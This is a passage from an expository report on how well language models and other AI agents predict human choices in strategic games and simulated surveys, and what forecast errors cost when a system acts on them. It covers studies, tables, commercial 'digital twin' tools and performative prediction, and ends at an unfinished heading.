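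The two effects could easily combine in a simulated international experiment. Ten dollars is roughly 250,000 Vietnamese dong, so a researcher who translates a trust game and converts the money both changes the language and multiplies every number by about 25,000. If the simulated Vietnamese players then send less than the Americans, the cause could be the model's knowledge of Vietnam, the language or the length of the numbers. Running the game in both languages, with the same numbers and the country stated each time, would help separate these causes.

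## Do the predictions hold for unfamiliar games, and what improves them?

Most of the games discussed so far are famous, and their results are in the text that models learned from. A model that forecasts an average of 36.73 for students in the guessing game may be repeating Nagel's result. Forecasts are most useful for situations that nobody has studied, such as a new auction format or a new rule for sharing costs, and accuracy on famous games may be a poor guide to accuracy there.

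### Telling prediction from recall

Researchers can make recall less useful by changing the payoffs. If hare paid 3 instead of 1 in the Indian stag hunt, the threshold for choosing stag would rise from 57% to 86%, and far fewer people would probably choose it. A model that only recalled a typical share for "the stag hunt" would give the same forecast for both versions. Kader and Lee's guessing game with *p* = 4/3 was a test of this kind, and most of their models failed it.

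Disguising a game's wording can also prevent recall, but the results are harder to interpret. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites research in which the story around a game dramatically changed a model's strategy, even though the payoffs stayed the same. If a model answers differently after a game is disguised, the cause may therefore be the new story rather than the loss of recall. Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving people the same disguised wording and checking whether their choices change too.

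The strongest test uses human choices that were made or first published after the model's training ended. For invented games, Teo recommends searching large public collections of web pages, papers and code for the payoffs and names before testing a model. Researchers should commit to this check in advance so that they can't dismiss an unwelcome result by claiming that the model had seen the game. But such a search can't cover a company's private training data.

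### A festival experiment in Barcelona

Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) used both disguised wording and new payoffs in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*. They started from an experiment other researchers had run at a games festival in Barcelona in December 2014. More than 500 visitors, aged 31 on average, played single-round games against random opponents and earned lottery tickets for their points. Each player chose one of two colours, which stood for cooperating and defecting.

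Two cooperators got 10 points each, and two defectors got 5 each. If only one player cooperated, that player got S points and the defector got T. S ranged from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15, which made 121 games. When S is below 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if T is above 10 and a stag hunt if T is below 10. When S is above 5 and T is below 10, it is a harmony game, in which cooperating is better whatever the other player does. When S is above 5 and T is above 10, it is a snowdrift game, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other.

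The original researchers sorted the players into types. Optimists (20%) cooperated when T was below 10, and pessimists (21%) when S was above 5. Envious players (30%) cooperated only when S was at least as large as T, so that they could not earn less than the other player. Trustful players (17%) always cooperated, and the remaining 12% followed no consistent rule. If that last group cooperates half the time, adding up the types gives the following cooperation rates.

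| Game | Types that cooperate | Expected cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony, S at least T | All | 94% |
| Harmony, S below T | All except the envious | 64% |
| Snowdrift | Pessimists and trustful | 44% |
| Stag hunt | Optimists and trustful | 43% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Trustful | 23% |

Over the whole grid this averages 47%, close to the 48% that the experimenters observed.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues had three small open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B) play each game 20 times. The prompts contained no personas. They also avoided words such as "opponent" and "cooperate", which in early trials had led the models to recall textbook games instead of reasoning about the payoffs. The table compares the results with human play. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error across the 121 games.

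| | Average cooperation | Typical error | Correlation with people | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | – | 0.78 |
| Llama | 40% | 18 points | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 57% | 25 points | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mistral | 72% | 30 points | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 31 points | 0.78 | – |

Llama's answers came closest to people's, and Qwen mostly played the equilibrium. The equilibrium is an easy benchmark to beat here, though. Judging by the mix of types, forecasting 50% for every game would give a typical error of about 23 points, which is lower than the error of Qwen, Mistral or the equilibrium. Only Llama did better, and some of its error must be chance, because a rate measured from 20 answers per game can easily be 10 points away from the model's true rate.

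Llama reproduced the human pattern only after the researchers had it reason through several steps and used Qwen to discard answers with faulty logic. When they asked for a one-word answer, its cooperation looked almost random. They revised the prompts to remove misunderstandings rather than to match the human data. However, they chose Llama for their main analysis after seeing which model fit best, so its score probably slightly overstates how well it predicts human choices.

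#### Predictions that nobody has checked

The researchers then let both S and T run from 0 to 20, which added 320 games that the festival visitors had not played. Llama cooperated at a high rate wherever S was at least as large as T, as envious players would. When both numbers were below 5, its choices looked nearly random. The researchers suspect that payoffs near zero make the structure of the game less clear to the model. If S is 1 and T is 2, for example, two cooperators get 10 each and two defectors get 5 each, while a lone cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 2. Both of Harsanyi and Selten's rules favour cooperation in this game, so it would be a good one to test with people.

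The researchers preregistered a human experiment to test these predictions, publishing its design in advance, but nobody appears to have published any results. The study therefore shows that Llama can fit the results of an old experiment, but not that it can predict those of a new one.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the models were repeating memorised results. First, the models can't have memorised the new games, but there are no human choices to compare with theirs in those games. Second, the three models played very differently despite having learned from similar text. This is weak evidence, because models can differ in what they recall. Llama is unlikely to have stored 121 cooperation rates, but it could have learned from descriptions of the original study that many people cooperate only when they can't fall behind.

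The prompts also never mentioned Barcelona. Llama would therefore make the same predictions for festival visitors in Spain and villagers in Uttar Pradesh.

### How predictable are choices in new games?

Whether an error of 18 points is large depends on how predictable people are. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) measured this without a language model in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They generated 2,416 two-player games with two options per player, and collected 93,460 choices from people in the United States. Each participant played 20 games, each against a new opponent, and saw no results until the end, so the data show how people play games they have never tried before.

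The researchers trained a neural network to take the eight payoffs of a game and predict the share of people choosing each option. They then used it as the upper limit for measuring completeness, with random guessing as the lower limit. Nash equilibrium scored only 22%. A level-1 model with risk aversion and some randomness in people's choices scored 82%. The randomness follows a standard formula, in which the probability of choosing A over B is

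P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−η[EU(A) − EU(B)])).

EU is the expected utility of an option, and η measures how reliably people pick the better option. In the Indian stag hunt, stag earns 0.5 on average against a random partner and hare earns 1, so a level-1 player who never made mistakes would always hunt hare. If η is 1 and level-1 players are risk-neutral, 38% of them hunt stag.

Letting η and the depth of reasoning vary from game to game raised completeness to 97%. People chose less reliably when the players' largest possible payoffs were unequal or when finding the equilibrium took more steps. They chose more reliably when one equilibrium gave both players their highest payoff. In a second experiment, people took longer and felt less sure of their choices in games that scored higher on the researchers' complexity index. A forecaster who assumes that people reason equally well in every game will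 therefore make avoidable errors.

The supplement to the 2024 preprint by Zhu and colleagues reports an average squared error of 0.0073 for the network, a typical miss of about 8.5 percentage points. Only about 39 people played each game, so even a perfect forecast would have had an average squared error of about 0.0043 by chance, given how the choices were split. More than half of the network's error was therefore probably noise in the human data, and the network captured most of what can be predicted from the payoffs.

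The results also held for new games. The researchers fitted their models to the main experiment and tested them on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants. The best interpretable model explained 91% of the variation in choices across games, compared with 26% for Nash equilibrium. First choices in unfamiliar two-option games are therefore highly predictable, at least for Americans recruited online. This suggests that human unpredictability doesn't explain Llama's larger error in Barcelona, although the games and players differed and Llama had no human choices to learn from.

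The network needed tens of thousands of choices and accepts only eight payoffs as input. Researchers would have to retrain it for a game with three options or a rule stated in words. A language model can read the rules of almost any game, so it would be useful to combine this flexibility with what researchers can learn about how people reason from a small amount of human data.

### Instructions taken from theory

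Benjamin Manning and John Horton try to predict how people play unfamiliar games in *General Social Agents* (March 2026 version). They argue that researchers who try enough prompts can match almost any set of human answers by accident. For example, telling a model to offer between $6 and $9 at random might reproduce how people share $20, but it makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. Telling it to be "self-interested but fair" could work for both amounts. Manning and Horton therefore take their instructions from economic theory, fit them to data from one game, and test them on other games before using them to predict anything new.

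Manning and Horton used the 108 students' choices in the original 11–20 game as their human data. Unmodified GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose 19 in 87% of 1,000 attempts. Manning and Horton wrote ten instructions for the model, most of which described how many steps ahead a player thinks (the player's level). They found the weights that brought the model's combined answers closest to the students' choices. An instruction to vary between levels 1 and 3 received 47% of the weight, and one to vary between levels 0 and 5 received 34%. Instructions to choose low numbers at random or take the safest option received most of the rest.

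They measured the remaining error with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D = Σ P(x) log[P(x) ÷ Q(x)],

where P(x) is the share of people choosing *x* and Q(x) is the predicted share. It is 0 for a perfect match. The weighted instructions reduced it from 2.7 to 0.3 in the original game.

The same instructions and weights also improved predictions for two variants that other students had played. In one, every request below 20 paid a guaranteed 17 shekels, so undercutting further cost nothing. The divergence fell from 0.93 to 0.15. In the other, a player who asked for 20 also won the bonus if the opponent asked for 11. The divergence fell from 0.95 to 0.28.

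Instructions with no basis in theory failed this check. Manning and Horton had GPT-4o imitate 20 historical figures, and the fitting gave 89% of the weight to Julius Caesar, with little improvement. They also found that the right mix of players who always chose a fixed number matched the students perfectly in the original game but did worse than unmodified GPT-4o in both variants, so a researcher who looked only at the original game would have chosen the worst method.

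#### Games that did not exist before

Manning and Horton next invented four games in which players chose a number from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 7. They collected the model's answers before recruiting 955 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, so the model could not have seen the human results. The theory-based instructions reduced the divergence by 53% to 73% compared with unmodified GPT-4o.

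For a larger test, the researchers defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the guaranteed points, and the size and conditions of the bonus. In one game, players choose a number from 5 to 14, receive that number of points minus 2, and each get 10 more if their numbers differ by exactly 6. Other games reward matching, so the family includes both coordination and competitive games. The researchers sampled 1,500 games at random and analysed the choices of 4,249 people in 1,490 of them, about three people per game. Because the sample was random, the average results apply to the whole family, even if a few of its games are in the training data.

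The table shows how much more probability, on average (geometric mean), the theory-based instructions gave to people's actual choices than each alternative did. The researchers preregistered every comparison except the one with the cognitive hierarchy model, which they added later.

| Alternative forecast | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-4o | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 1.48 |
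| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Equal probability for every option | 1.22 |

The last row shows that the other benchmarks were easy to beat. Dividing the ratios shows that giving every option the same probability predicted people about 26% better than unmodified GPT-4o and 13% better than equilibrium. This uniform forecast requires no knowledge of the games or the players, yet it achieves roughly half of the gain over GPT-4o, measured in logarithms. It did better even though Manning and Horton had already mixed 20% random play into the GPT-4o and equilibrium forecasts so that neither gave zero probability to a choice someone made.

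The remaining 22% is a real but modest improvement. In a game with ten options, an even forecast gives each one 10%, and a ratio of 1.22 would raise the probability of a person's actual choice to about 12%. The improvement looks larger on another measure, since the option that the instructed model chose most often matched the person's choice 24% of the time, compared with about 9% for a random guess. The gain appeared in both coordination and competitive games, but it was statistically clear against the even forecast for only seven of the 11 kinds of bonus.

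This is still the best evidence that a model can use a little data from one game to predict choices in others. The researchers fixed the weights months before they created the family of games, and compared each prediction with choices in the same game. But they used only GPT-4o, and newer models might need less help or different instructions.

### Describing players by what they did earlier

While the weights above describe a whole group, *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes individual players by their behaviour in earlier experiments. One language model reads a participant's record and rates features such as how sharply the person cuts contributions after others give nothing. Another model uses the ratings and their supporting evidence to play a new version of the game. The researchers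 select the features that most improve predictions on some experiments, then test them on different people and rules. The human data became public after the main models' reported training cutoffs, so the models are unlikely to be recalling it.

The November 2026 study covers public goods games, three-player bargaining over chips, and Manning and Horton's money-request games. The scores below can be read like completeness multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the forecast was as accurate as an uninformed one, and 100 means it predicted the results about as well as a second sample of people would.

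| | Public goods | Bargaining | Money requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best general-purpose persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| Every available feature | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |
| Best single feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |

The best single feature varied by game. It was withdrawing after others behaved badly in public goods games, a tendency to propose large packages in bargaining, and sensitivity to payoffs in money requests. Adding more features did not clearly help in any game and made predictions significantly worse in bargaining. The supporting evidence in these one-feature profiles can include a player's actual contributions, so some of the benefit may come from those numbers and not from the rating.

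The high score in the money-request games comes from comparing the distribution of requests across groups of games with the same kind of bonus. When Na and colleagues instead compared predictions with people's choices in each exact game, the model without a profile did better than those with profiles. Grouping can hide such errors because a simulation that swaps the results of two games can still produce the right overall distribution. The profiles may have helped the model predict which requests are common, but not how people respond when the rules change.

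The public goods result is stronger because the researchers compared simulated and human outcomes separately for each of 40 new designs. They predicted how much the group earned relative to what it could have earned, so the result doesn't show that the model predicted each player's contributions correctly.

Profiles worked much less reliably in a different type of game. The best profile from the money-request games scored −68.0 in public goods games, far worse than using no profile. However, profiles from public goods games and bargaining improved the pooled predictions for money requests, perhaps because repeated interaction reveals more about a person than one choice does. A profile that works on new payoffs therefore may not help when the structure of the game changes.

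### Predicting choices from messages

When players can talk before they choose, forecasters can also use what they say. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Human Strategic Decisions*, Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann gave GPT-5 and paid human forecasters the same transcripts of players' messages in three laboratory games and asked them to predict what the players would do next. According to the conference abstract, GPT-5 was consistently more accurate than the human forecasters. It did best when the players' interests were aligned and both could send messages.

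Almost all of GPT-5's advantage came from correctly predicting cooperation. Both GPT-5 and the human forecasters struggled to predict defection, and missing a defection is often the worse mistake for someone deciding whether to trust a partner. The abstract gives no figures, so it is unclear how much GPT-5 learned from the messages, or whether it outperformed a rule that always predicts cooperation.

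*Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) studied a repeated game in which a computer-controlled seller shows a hotel review to a person, who decides whether to accept the hotel. The seller knows the hotel's quality and may choose a misleading review. The researchers had language models play the customer, then trained simpler programs on the simulated choices to predict real people's decisions. With enough simulated data, these programs were more accurate than ones trained on the available human data. But the differences were small, as all seven methods they compared, with and without human data, were between 77.5% and 80.1% accurate.

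Human data mattered more for *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match what happens. If a calibrated program gives many customers a 70% chance of accepting, about 70% of them accept. Programs trained only on simulated choices were significantly less calibrated, and adding human choices to the training data largely fixed this. Simulated choices may be enough for predicting which option a person is more likely to choose, but deciding how large a risk to take requires reliable probabilities.

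People considered the wording of a hotel's review when deciding whether to accept it, but they were also strongly influenced by whether earlier reviews had proved honest. Simulated players produced better training data when their choices depended on this history, as people's did, than when they reacted mainly to the tone of the current review. So a model can interpret messages well and still mispredict people who have learned not to believe them.

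### Better predictions for new games, but not yet for new populations

In these studies, some gains carried over to games with new rules. On average, theory-based instructions improved predictions in hundreds of thousands of related games, and behavioural profiles improved predictions of group earnings in new public goods games. Both methods started from human data from a similar game, and neither has been shown to capture how populations differ.

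Manning and Horton come closest to testing transfer to a new population, because they fitted their instructions to college students and tested them on Prolific workers. In the 1–10 version of the money-request game, the workers most often chose 8, whereas the students' most common choice had been 17, which corresponds to 7. The model's predictions were closer to the workers' choices than the students' data were. This may not show transfer to a new population, because the game had changed too. The bonus was 10 points instead of 20, so players gave up more with each step down, relative to the possible gain. In equilibrium, this raises the average choice from 6.75 to 8 on the 1–10 scale. The change in incentives could therefore explain why the workers chose higher numbers, even if the two groups think alike.

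Zhu and colleagues recruited only Americans for both experiments, and Na and colleagues did not compare demographic groups. Value personas improved estimates of survey answers in several countries, but that test did not include choices in games.

To test this directly, researchers could fit one set of instructions to Indian players and another to American players in one game, then use both sets to predict each population in a second game. If the instructions capture a lasting difference, each set should predict its own population better than the other set does. If both sets work equally well for both populations, the instructions have captured something about people in general, but nothing about how the two populations differ.

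## What does a wrong prediction cost an AI system that acts on it?

A system that uses a forecast to choose between two actions loses nothing from an error that leaves its choice unchanged. Suppose an AI system can start a joint project, which pays 10 if a partner joins and 0 if not, or work alone for a certain 6. If a share *q* of partners join, starting the project earns 10*q* on average, so it is the better choice when *q* is above 60%. A forecast on the wrong side of 60% costs

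loss per play = 10 × |q − 0.6|,

and a forecast on the right side costs nothing, however inaccurate it is.

Suppose 70% of partners join in country A and 40% in country B, but the system forecasts 65% for both, so it starts the project in both. This is the right choice in A, but in B the project earns 4 on average instead of 6, so the system loses 2 per play. The table compares this forecast with four others.

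| Forecast for A and B | Average error | Loss per play in A | Loss per play in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% and 65% | 15 points | 0 | 2 |
| 55% and 55% | 15 points | 1 | 0 |
| 59% and 39% | 6 points | 1 | 0 |
| 61% and 59% | 14 points | 0 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 25 points | 0 | 0 |

The system loses a point per play in A with the most accurate forecast in the table, 59% and 39%, and loses nothing with the least accurate. Accuracy still limits the loss, which can't be more than a tenth of a point for each percentage point of error. If 59% of partners join and the system forecasts 61%, it makes the wrong choice but loses only 0.1 points.

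The payoffs also determine whether the system needs a separate prediction for each country. If the payoff for working alone were 8, the threshold would be 80% and the system should work alone in both. If it were 3, the system should start the project in both. The difference between A and B affects the choice only when the threshold is between 40% and 70%. With the original payoffs, a system given only the true average of 55% would always work alone and get 6, while one given both countries' shares would get 7 in A and 6 in B.

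### When everyone has to join

Some projects fail if a single person stays out. If ten people must all join and each does so independently with probability 0.9, the group succeeds 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. Now suppose that half the groups consist of people who always join and the other half of people who join with probability 0.8. The average person is exactly as likely to join as before, but the success rate is

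½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8¹⁰ = 55%.

A system that starts such a project whenever success is more likely than not would wrongly turn the project down if it knew only the average.

The success rate also depends on who is grouped with whom. If every group had five people of each kind, it would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. If all ten members always made the same choice as one another, as copies of one model tend to, it would be 90%. In every case 90% of individuals join, so the error in the share and the dispersion ratio can't distinguish these populations. A forecaster has to predict how much groups differ from one another. A simulation in which everyone follows the majority would predict certain success, and in Ziaei's survey test the trained model came closest to giving everyone the majority answer in countries such as Nigeria.

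### People against models in Colonel Blotto

In the Colonel Blotto game, a good choice depends on the full range of strategies opponents might use. *Not Yet* describes three tournaments between strategies that people and models submitted in late 2025. Each strategy divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. The player who made more trips to a state won it, and the player who won more states won the match. Every strategy played every other one once, earning a point for a win and half a point for a tie.

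People wrote all 205 strategies in the first tournament. The second added one strategy from each of several models, and the third had 207 strategies from people and 207 from 26 models. People took the top ten places in both the second and third tournaments. These are some scores from the third tournament, out of a possible 413.

| Strategies | Points |
|---|---|
| Best person | 357 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, average | 294 |
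| Grok 4, average | 291 |
| GPT-5, average | 277 |
| All people, average | 238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, average | 178 |
| All models, average | 175 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average | 67 |

The strongest models tested still did much better than the average person, and the result predates the strongest models of late 2026.

The obvious strategy is to split the trips evenly, with 11 in eight states and 12 in the ninth. A player who expects this can give up four states and concentrate on the other five. The winner of the first tournament submitted 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13, which beats an even split by five states to four. Against another leading strategy (1, 1, 1, 1, 21, 21, 21, 18, 15), the winner's 4 and 3 trips were enough to win the first and third states, which decided the match.

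In the third tournament, 48% of people's strategies put more than 11 trips into each of exactly five states, compared with 19% of the models' strategies. More than a quarter of the models' strategies had just one such state, compared with 7% of people's. The models also used a narrow set of numbers, with 85% ending in 0, 1 or 2, compared with 61% for people. The researchers conclude that people used rules of thumb better suited to their opponents, while models used stereotyped templates.

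People hardly changed their strategies when models joined, so people probably did not win by predicting what the models would do. The tournaments tested play rather than forecasting, so they don't show whether the models misjudged their opponents. Because a match depends on winning a majority of states, a small lead in states led to a larger lead in points. People won an average of 4.63 states per match and models 4.37, but people earned about 58% of the available points and models 42%.

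### Agents that cook with people

Wrong predictions are more dangerous when players cooperate than when they compete. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) show this with two small examples in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In a competitive game, an agent that expects a perfect opponent might choose a move that guarantees 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, an agent that expects a perfect partner might aim for 8 points and get only 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

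They tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they serve. The agents were small neural networks that learned only this game, not language models. Some practised with copies of themselves or with other agents. Another practised with an imitation of a human cook, fitted to recordings of people playing together. In a study with 60 people, the agent that had practised with the imitation scored higher than the others in three of five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

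The other agents failed because they expected people to behave like them. In one kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited for their partner to serve soup from it while the partner filled the other pot. In another, they expected everyone to walk around the kitchen in the same direction, and kept bumping into their partner until the partner gave way.

Carroll and colleagues also built a planner that worked out the best response to its partner's predicted moves. It did well when it had an exact model of a simulated partner, but got stuck in loops when its model was fitted to other players. The planner treated its predictions as certain, so it was probably poorly prepared for a partner who did something else.

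Later researchers trained agents with a wider variety of partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows why training with optimal partners is not enough. When a person tried to cook tomato soup, an agent that ignored this preference added onions and produced worthless mixed soups. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent that had learned several ways of working together played with 25 people. In one kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to score higher than people did with an expert human partner.

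In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners, and trained their agent to predict what would happen next. In a test with 73 people, the agent scored higher than five others, four of which had been trained in the kitchens used for the test. Participants also rated it the most adaptable.

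An agent must also act on its predictions. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found that *Overcooked* agents worked better with people when they predicted their partner's behaviour, and better still when their choice of action depended explicitly on the prediction. For example, an agent that expects its partner to deliver a finished soup can start on the next one. In the battle of the sexes, GPT-4 predicted its partner's turn-taking but did not adapt to it.

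### Simulated customers and citizens

Companies already use simulated populations to inform decisions. The American pharmacy and health company CVS Health works with the start-up Simile to build "agentic twins" of real people. CVS Health's *The Flight Simulator for Management* describes using 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 people to study questions such as why patients stop taking their medicine. The company reports that the simulations agreed with its earlier findings "up to 95%" of the time. That figure is the best result, so it doesn't show how large the errors usually are or which customers they affect.

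CVS Health also cites earlier research by Simile's founders, who interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each and built an agent for each person. The agents predicted people's survey answers about 85% as accurately as people repeated their own answers later. For example, if people gave the same answer again 80% of the time, the agents would be right about 68% of the time. The tests included economic games, but CVS Health gives figures only for the surveys and for experiments that measured the effect of a treatment.

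That gap matters because the company wants to move beyond surveys. It has begun to simulate conversations between agents and plans to simulate how competitors might react to its decisions. Accurate survey answers are weak evidence that a simulation will get these strategic situations right.

According to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), Simile now says its responses are 85% to 99% accurate, depending on the scenario and the population. CVS Health's investment arm is one of Simile's investors, so neither company is a neutral judge. Simile also charges more for larger panels of agents, but a larger panel may not be more accurate, because adding agents reduces chance variation without correcting the model's mistakes. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) built their own simulated American electorate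 with GPT-5.4 and found that increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

Morris and his colleagues work with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has the opposite interest. They still found that the simulation came within about 2 points of real polls on approval of President Trump and on voting intentions for Congress, though it missed by 12.8 points on awareness of recent events in Venezuela. It did best on familiar political questions, where a company would need a simulation least.

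The consultancy EY used simulated people from another start-up, Aaru, to recreate its survey of 3,600 wealthy investors in more than 30 markets. EY's *How AI simulation accelerates growth in wealth and asset management* reports a median correlation of 90% across 53 questions. As with rankings of countries by trust, forecasts can correlate highly with the real figures and still be far from them. Forecasts of 45%, 50% and 55% would correlate perfectly with real shares of 20%, 50% and 80%, but a system that acts only when the share is above 60% would wrongly fail to act on the third question.

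EY argues that its simulation sometimes predicts behaviour better than its survey does. In the survey, 82% of heirs said they would keep their parents' financial adviser, while the simulation predicted 43% and industry studies put the real figure at 20% to 30%. But EY gives only two such examples, chosen after the results were known, so they don't show how often the simulation is closer to real behaviour when it disagrees with the survey.

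Other organisations have been more cautious. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter say the polling company Gallup interviewed about 1,000 members of its panel, starting in autumn 2025, to build agents with Simile. They give no figures but describe early results as close enough to justify more research, and they say Gallup will not use simulated answers in its published population estimates. According to Banking Dive, simulated people in a pilot by the credit union Navy Federal and the survey company Qualtrics handled practical questions well but had more difficulty with questions involving emotion.

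GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, has built a tool called Echo that shows officials how different kinds of citizens might react to a draft announcement. GovTech's *Before It Goes Public* describes a simulated business owner who objects to the cost of a wage scheme and a simulated critic who asks what will happen when its funding ends. The personas draw on transcripts of local focus groups. The agency says the reactions are "hypotheses, not conclusions" and uses them to prepare for focus groups with real people. A wrong reaction therefore wastes some of the officials' time but doesn't decide the policy.

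### Who bears the errors

Errors often fall mainly on the people a forecast describes worst. Suppose that 90% of a system's users live in country A and 10% in country B, and that it acts for them in the joint-project game. Across all users, 67% of partners join, so a system that relies on this average starts the project in both countries. The average loss is only 0.2 per play, which its developer might find acceptable, but all of it falls on users in B, who each lose 2 per play.

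Simulated surveys have errors of this kind. In the study by Morris and colleagues, the average error was 6.6 points for the whole population but 13.8 for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the total. In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) found that simulated surveys were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

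Developers can't correct prediction errors by adjusting every forecast in the same direction. Morris and colleagues found that their model made Democrats and Republicans too similar, with both too close to an even split. But Smith (2026), a companion Pew chapter in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

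When a system predicts wrongly, its partners can lose more than it does. Suppose partners face the same payoffs as the system, and the system wrongly works alone in country A. It loses 1 per play, while its partners lose 7 on average because the 70% who try to join get 0 instead of 10. If the system wrongly tries to join in B, it loses 2 per play, but its partners gain 4 on average because those who join now succeed. A developer who counts only the system's own earnings would therefore make it too reluctant to cooperate.

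For the same reason, working alone is not a neutral choice when data are scarce. A system that cooperated only with well-studied populations would turn away people in other countries even where most of them would have cooperated.

### Using imperfect forecasts

A poor forecast can be better than the guess it replaces. Someone from country A who assumes that people in country B behave the same way would expect 70% of them to join, and would lose 2 per play. Indian players in Jackson and Xing's experiment made a similar mistake when they expected Americans to choose as Indians did. A model's prediction of 55% for country B would be wrong by 15 points but would lead to the correct choice.

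Some evidence suggests that models compare well with human forecasters. Synthetic Users, a company that sells simulated research participants, summarises a 2026 evaluation by Ashokkumar and colleagues of 70 survey experiments. The models' predicted effects correlated with the real effects about as strongly as people's combined forecasts did, including for studies published after the model's training. But the predicted effects were systematically too large. Such forecasts could help an organisation choose which of several messages to test first, but could mislead it about whether the best message is worth its cost.

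#### Local data

A small amount of local data can prevent most of the loss in the joint-project example. Suppose the system first observes 20 people in each country and starts the project only where at least 12 of them join. It would then choose correctly about 89% of the time in A and 94% in B. Its average loss would be about 0.1 per play, compared with 1 for the forecast of 65% everywhere. A sample of 20 often leads to the wrong choice when the true share is close to 60%, but the loss from those mistakes is small.

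The observations have to come from the people the system will deal with, and from choices with real consequences. Before collecting them, developers can also run checks that don't require a large survey. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) propose testing whether simulated opinions are logically consistent and match what people familiar with the topic expect. These checks can expose a bad simulation, but a simulation that passes both could still be wrong about the share of people who make each choice.

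#### Stated uncertainty

A forecast should also include its uncertainty, which determines whether more data are worth collecting. Suppose a system's forecast is that the share of partners who join is equally likely to be 80% or 50%. The average is 65%, so starting the project earns an average of 6.5, more than working alone. If the system could first find out which share is correct, it would start the project in the first case and work alone in the second. It would then earn an average of 7, so the information is worth 0.5 per play. A system that forecast 65% with no uncertainty would make the same choice today but gain nothing from more data.

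CVS Health attaches a confidence score from 0% to 100% to its simulated results. Such scores are useful only if they are calibrated. A company should check calibration separately for each population, since scores could be right on average but too high for the customers the company knows least about.

#### Reversible action

If an action is easy to undo, a wrong forecast does no more harm than the trial itself. The British government's guidance *Test and Learn* recommends starting small and adapting to the evidence before committing to a large programme. CVS Health likewise relies on studies with real people for high-stakes decisions.

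The effects of a trial are harder to reverse in coordination games, because a failed attempt can change what people do next. In the stag hunt in Uttar Pradesh, only 42% of high-caste men tried to cooperate again after their partner had failed to cooperate. A developer can limit this damage by running the trial with people the system won't work with later. Guaranteeing participants a payoff of at least 6 would protect them from a loss, but it would also remove the risk of joining, so the trial would overstate how many people would join without a guarantee.

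## Does acting on a prediction change the behaviour predicted?

The joint-project example assumed that 70% of people in country A would join regardless of what the system predicted, and that they would treat an AI system as they treat one another. Either assumption can be wrong. People may change their minds after hearing the prediction, the system may change their situation by acting on the prediction, or they may behave differently towards a machine.

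### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because people would react to an authoritative forecast and change the outcome. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied that a forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts that year.

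Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, give a simple version of the argument. A private forecast has no effect on events, but a public one may. If the forecaster announces a share *x* and the share that results is R(*x*), the public forecast comes true when

R(x) = x.

The result can't be lower than an announced forecast of 0% or higher than an announced forecast of 100%. If the result also never jumps as the announced forecast rises, at least one forecast from 0% to 100% must equal the result that follows it.

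For example, suppose that 52% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to back a winner, so the candidate gains half a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. A published forecast of 52% would then be wrong, because it would raise support to 53%, but a forecast of 54% would be correct. If voters instead sympathised with the underdog, and the candidate lost half a point for every point above 50%, the correct public forecast would be about 51.3%. In a survey experiment, *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* found that news of a party's gains in the polls drew more voters to that party, and found no sympathy for underdogs.

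To find a correct public forecast, the forecaster has to know how people will react to it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct one may exist that no forecaster can find. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that, in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not even be possible unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

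### When two forecasts both come true

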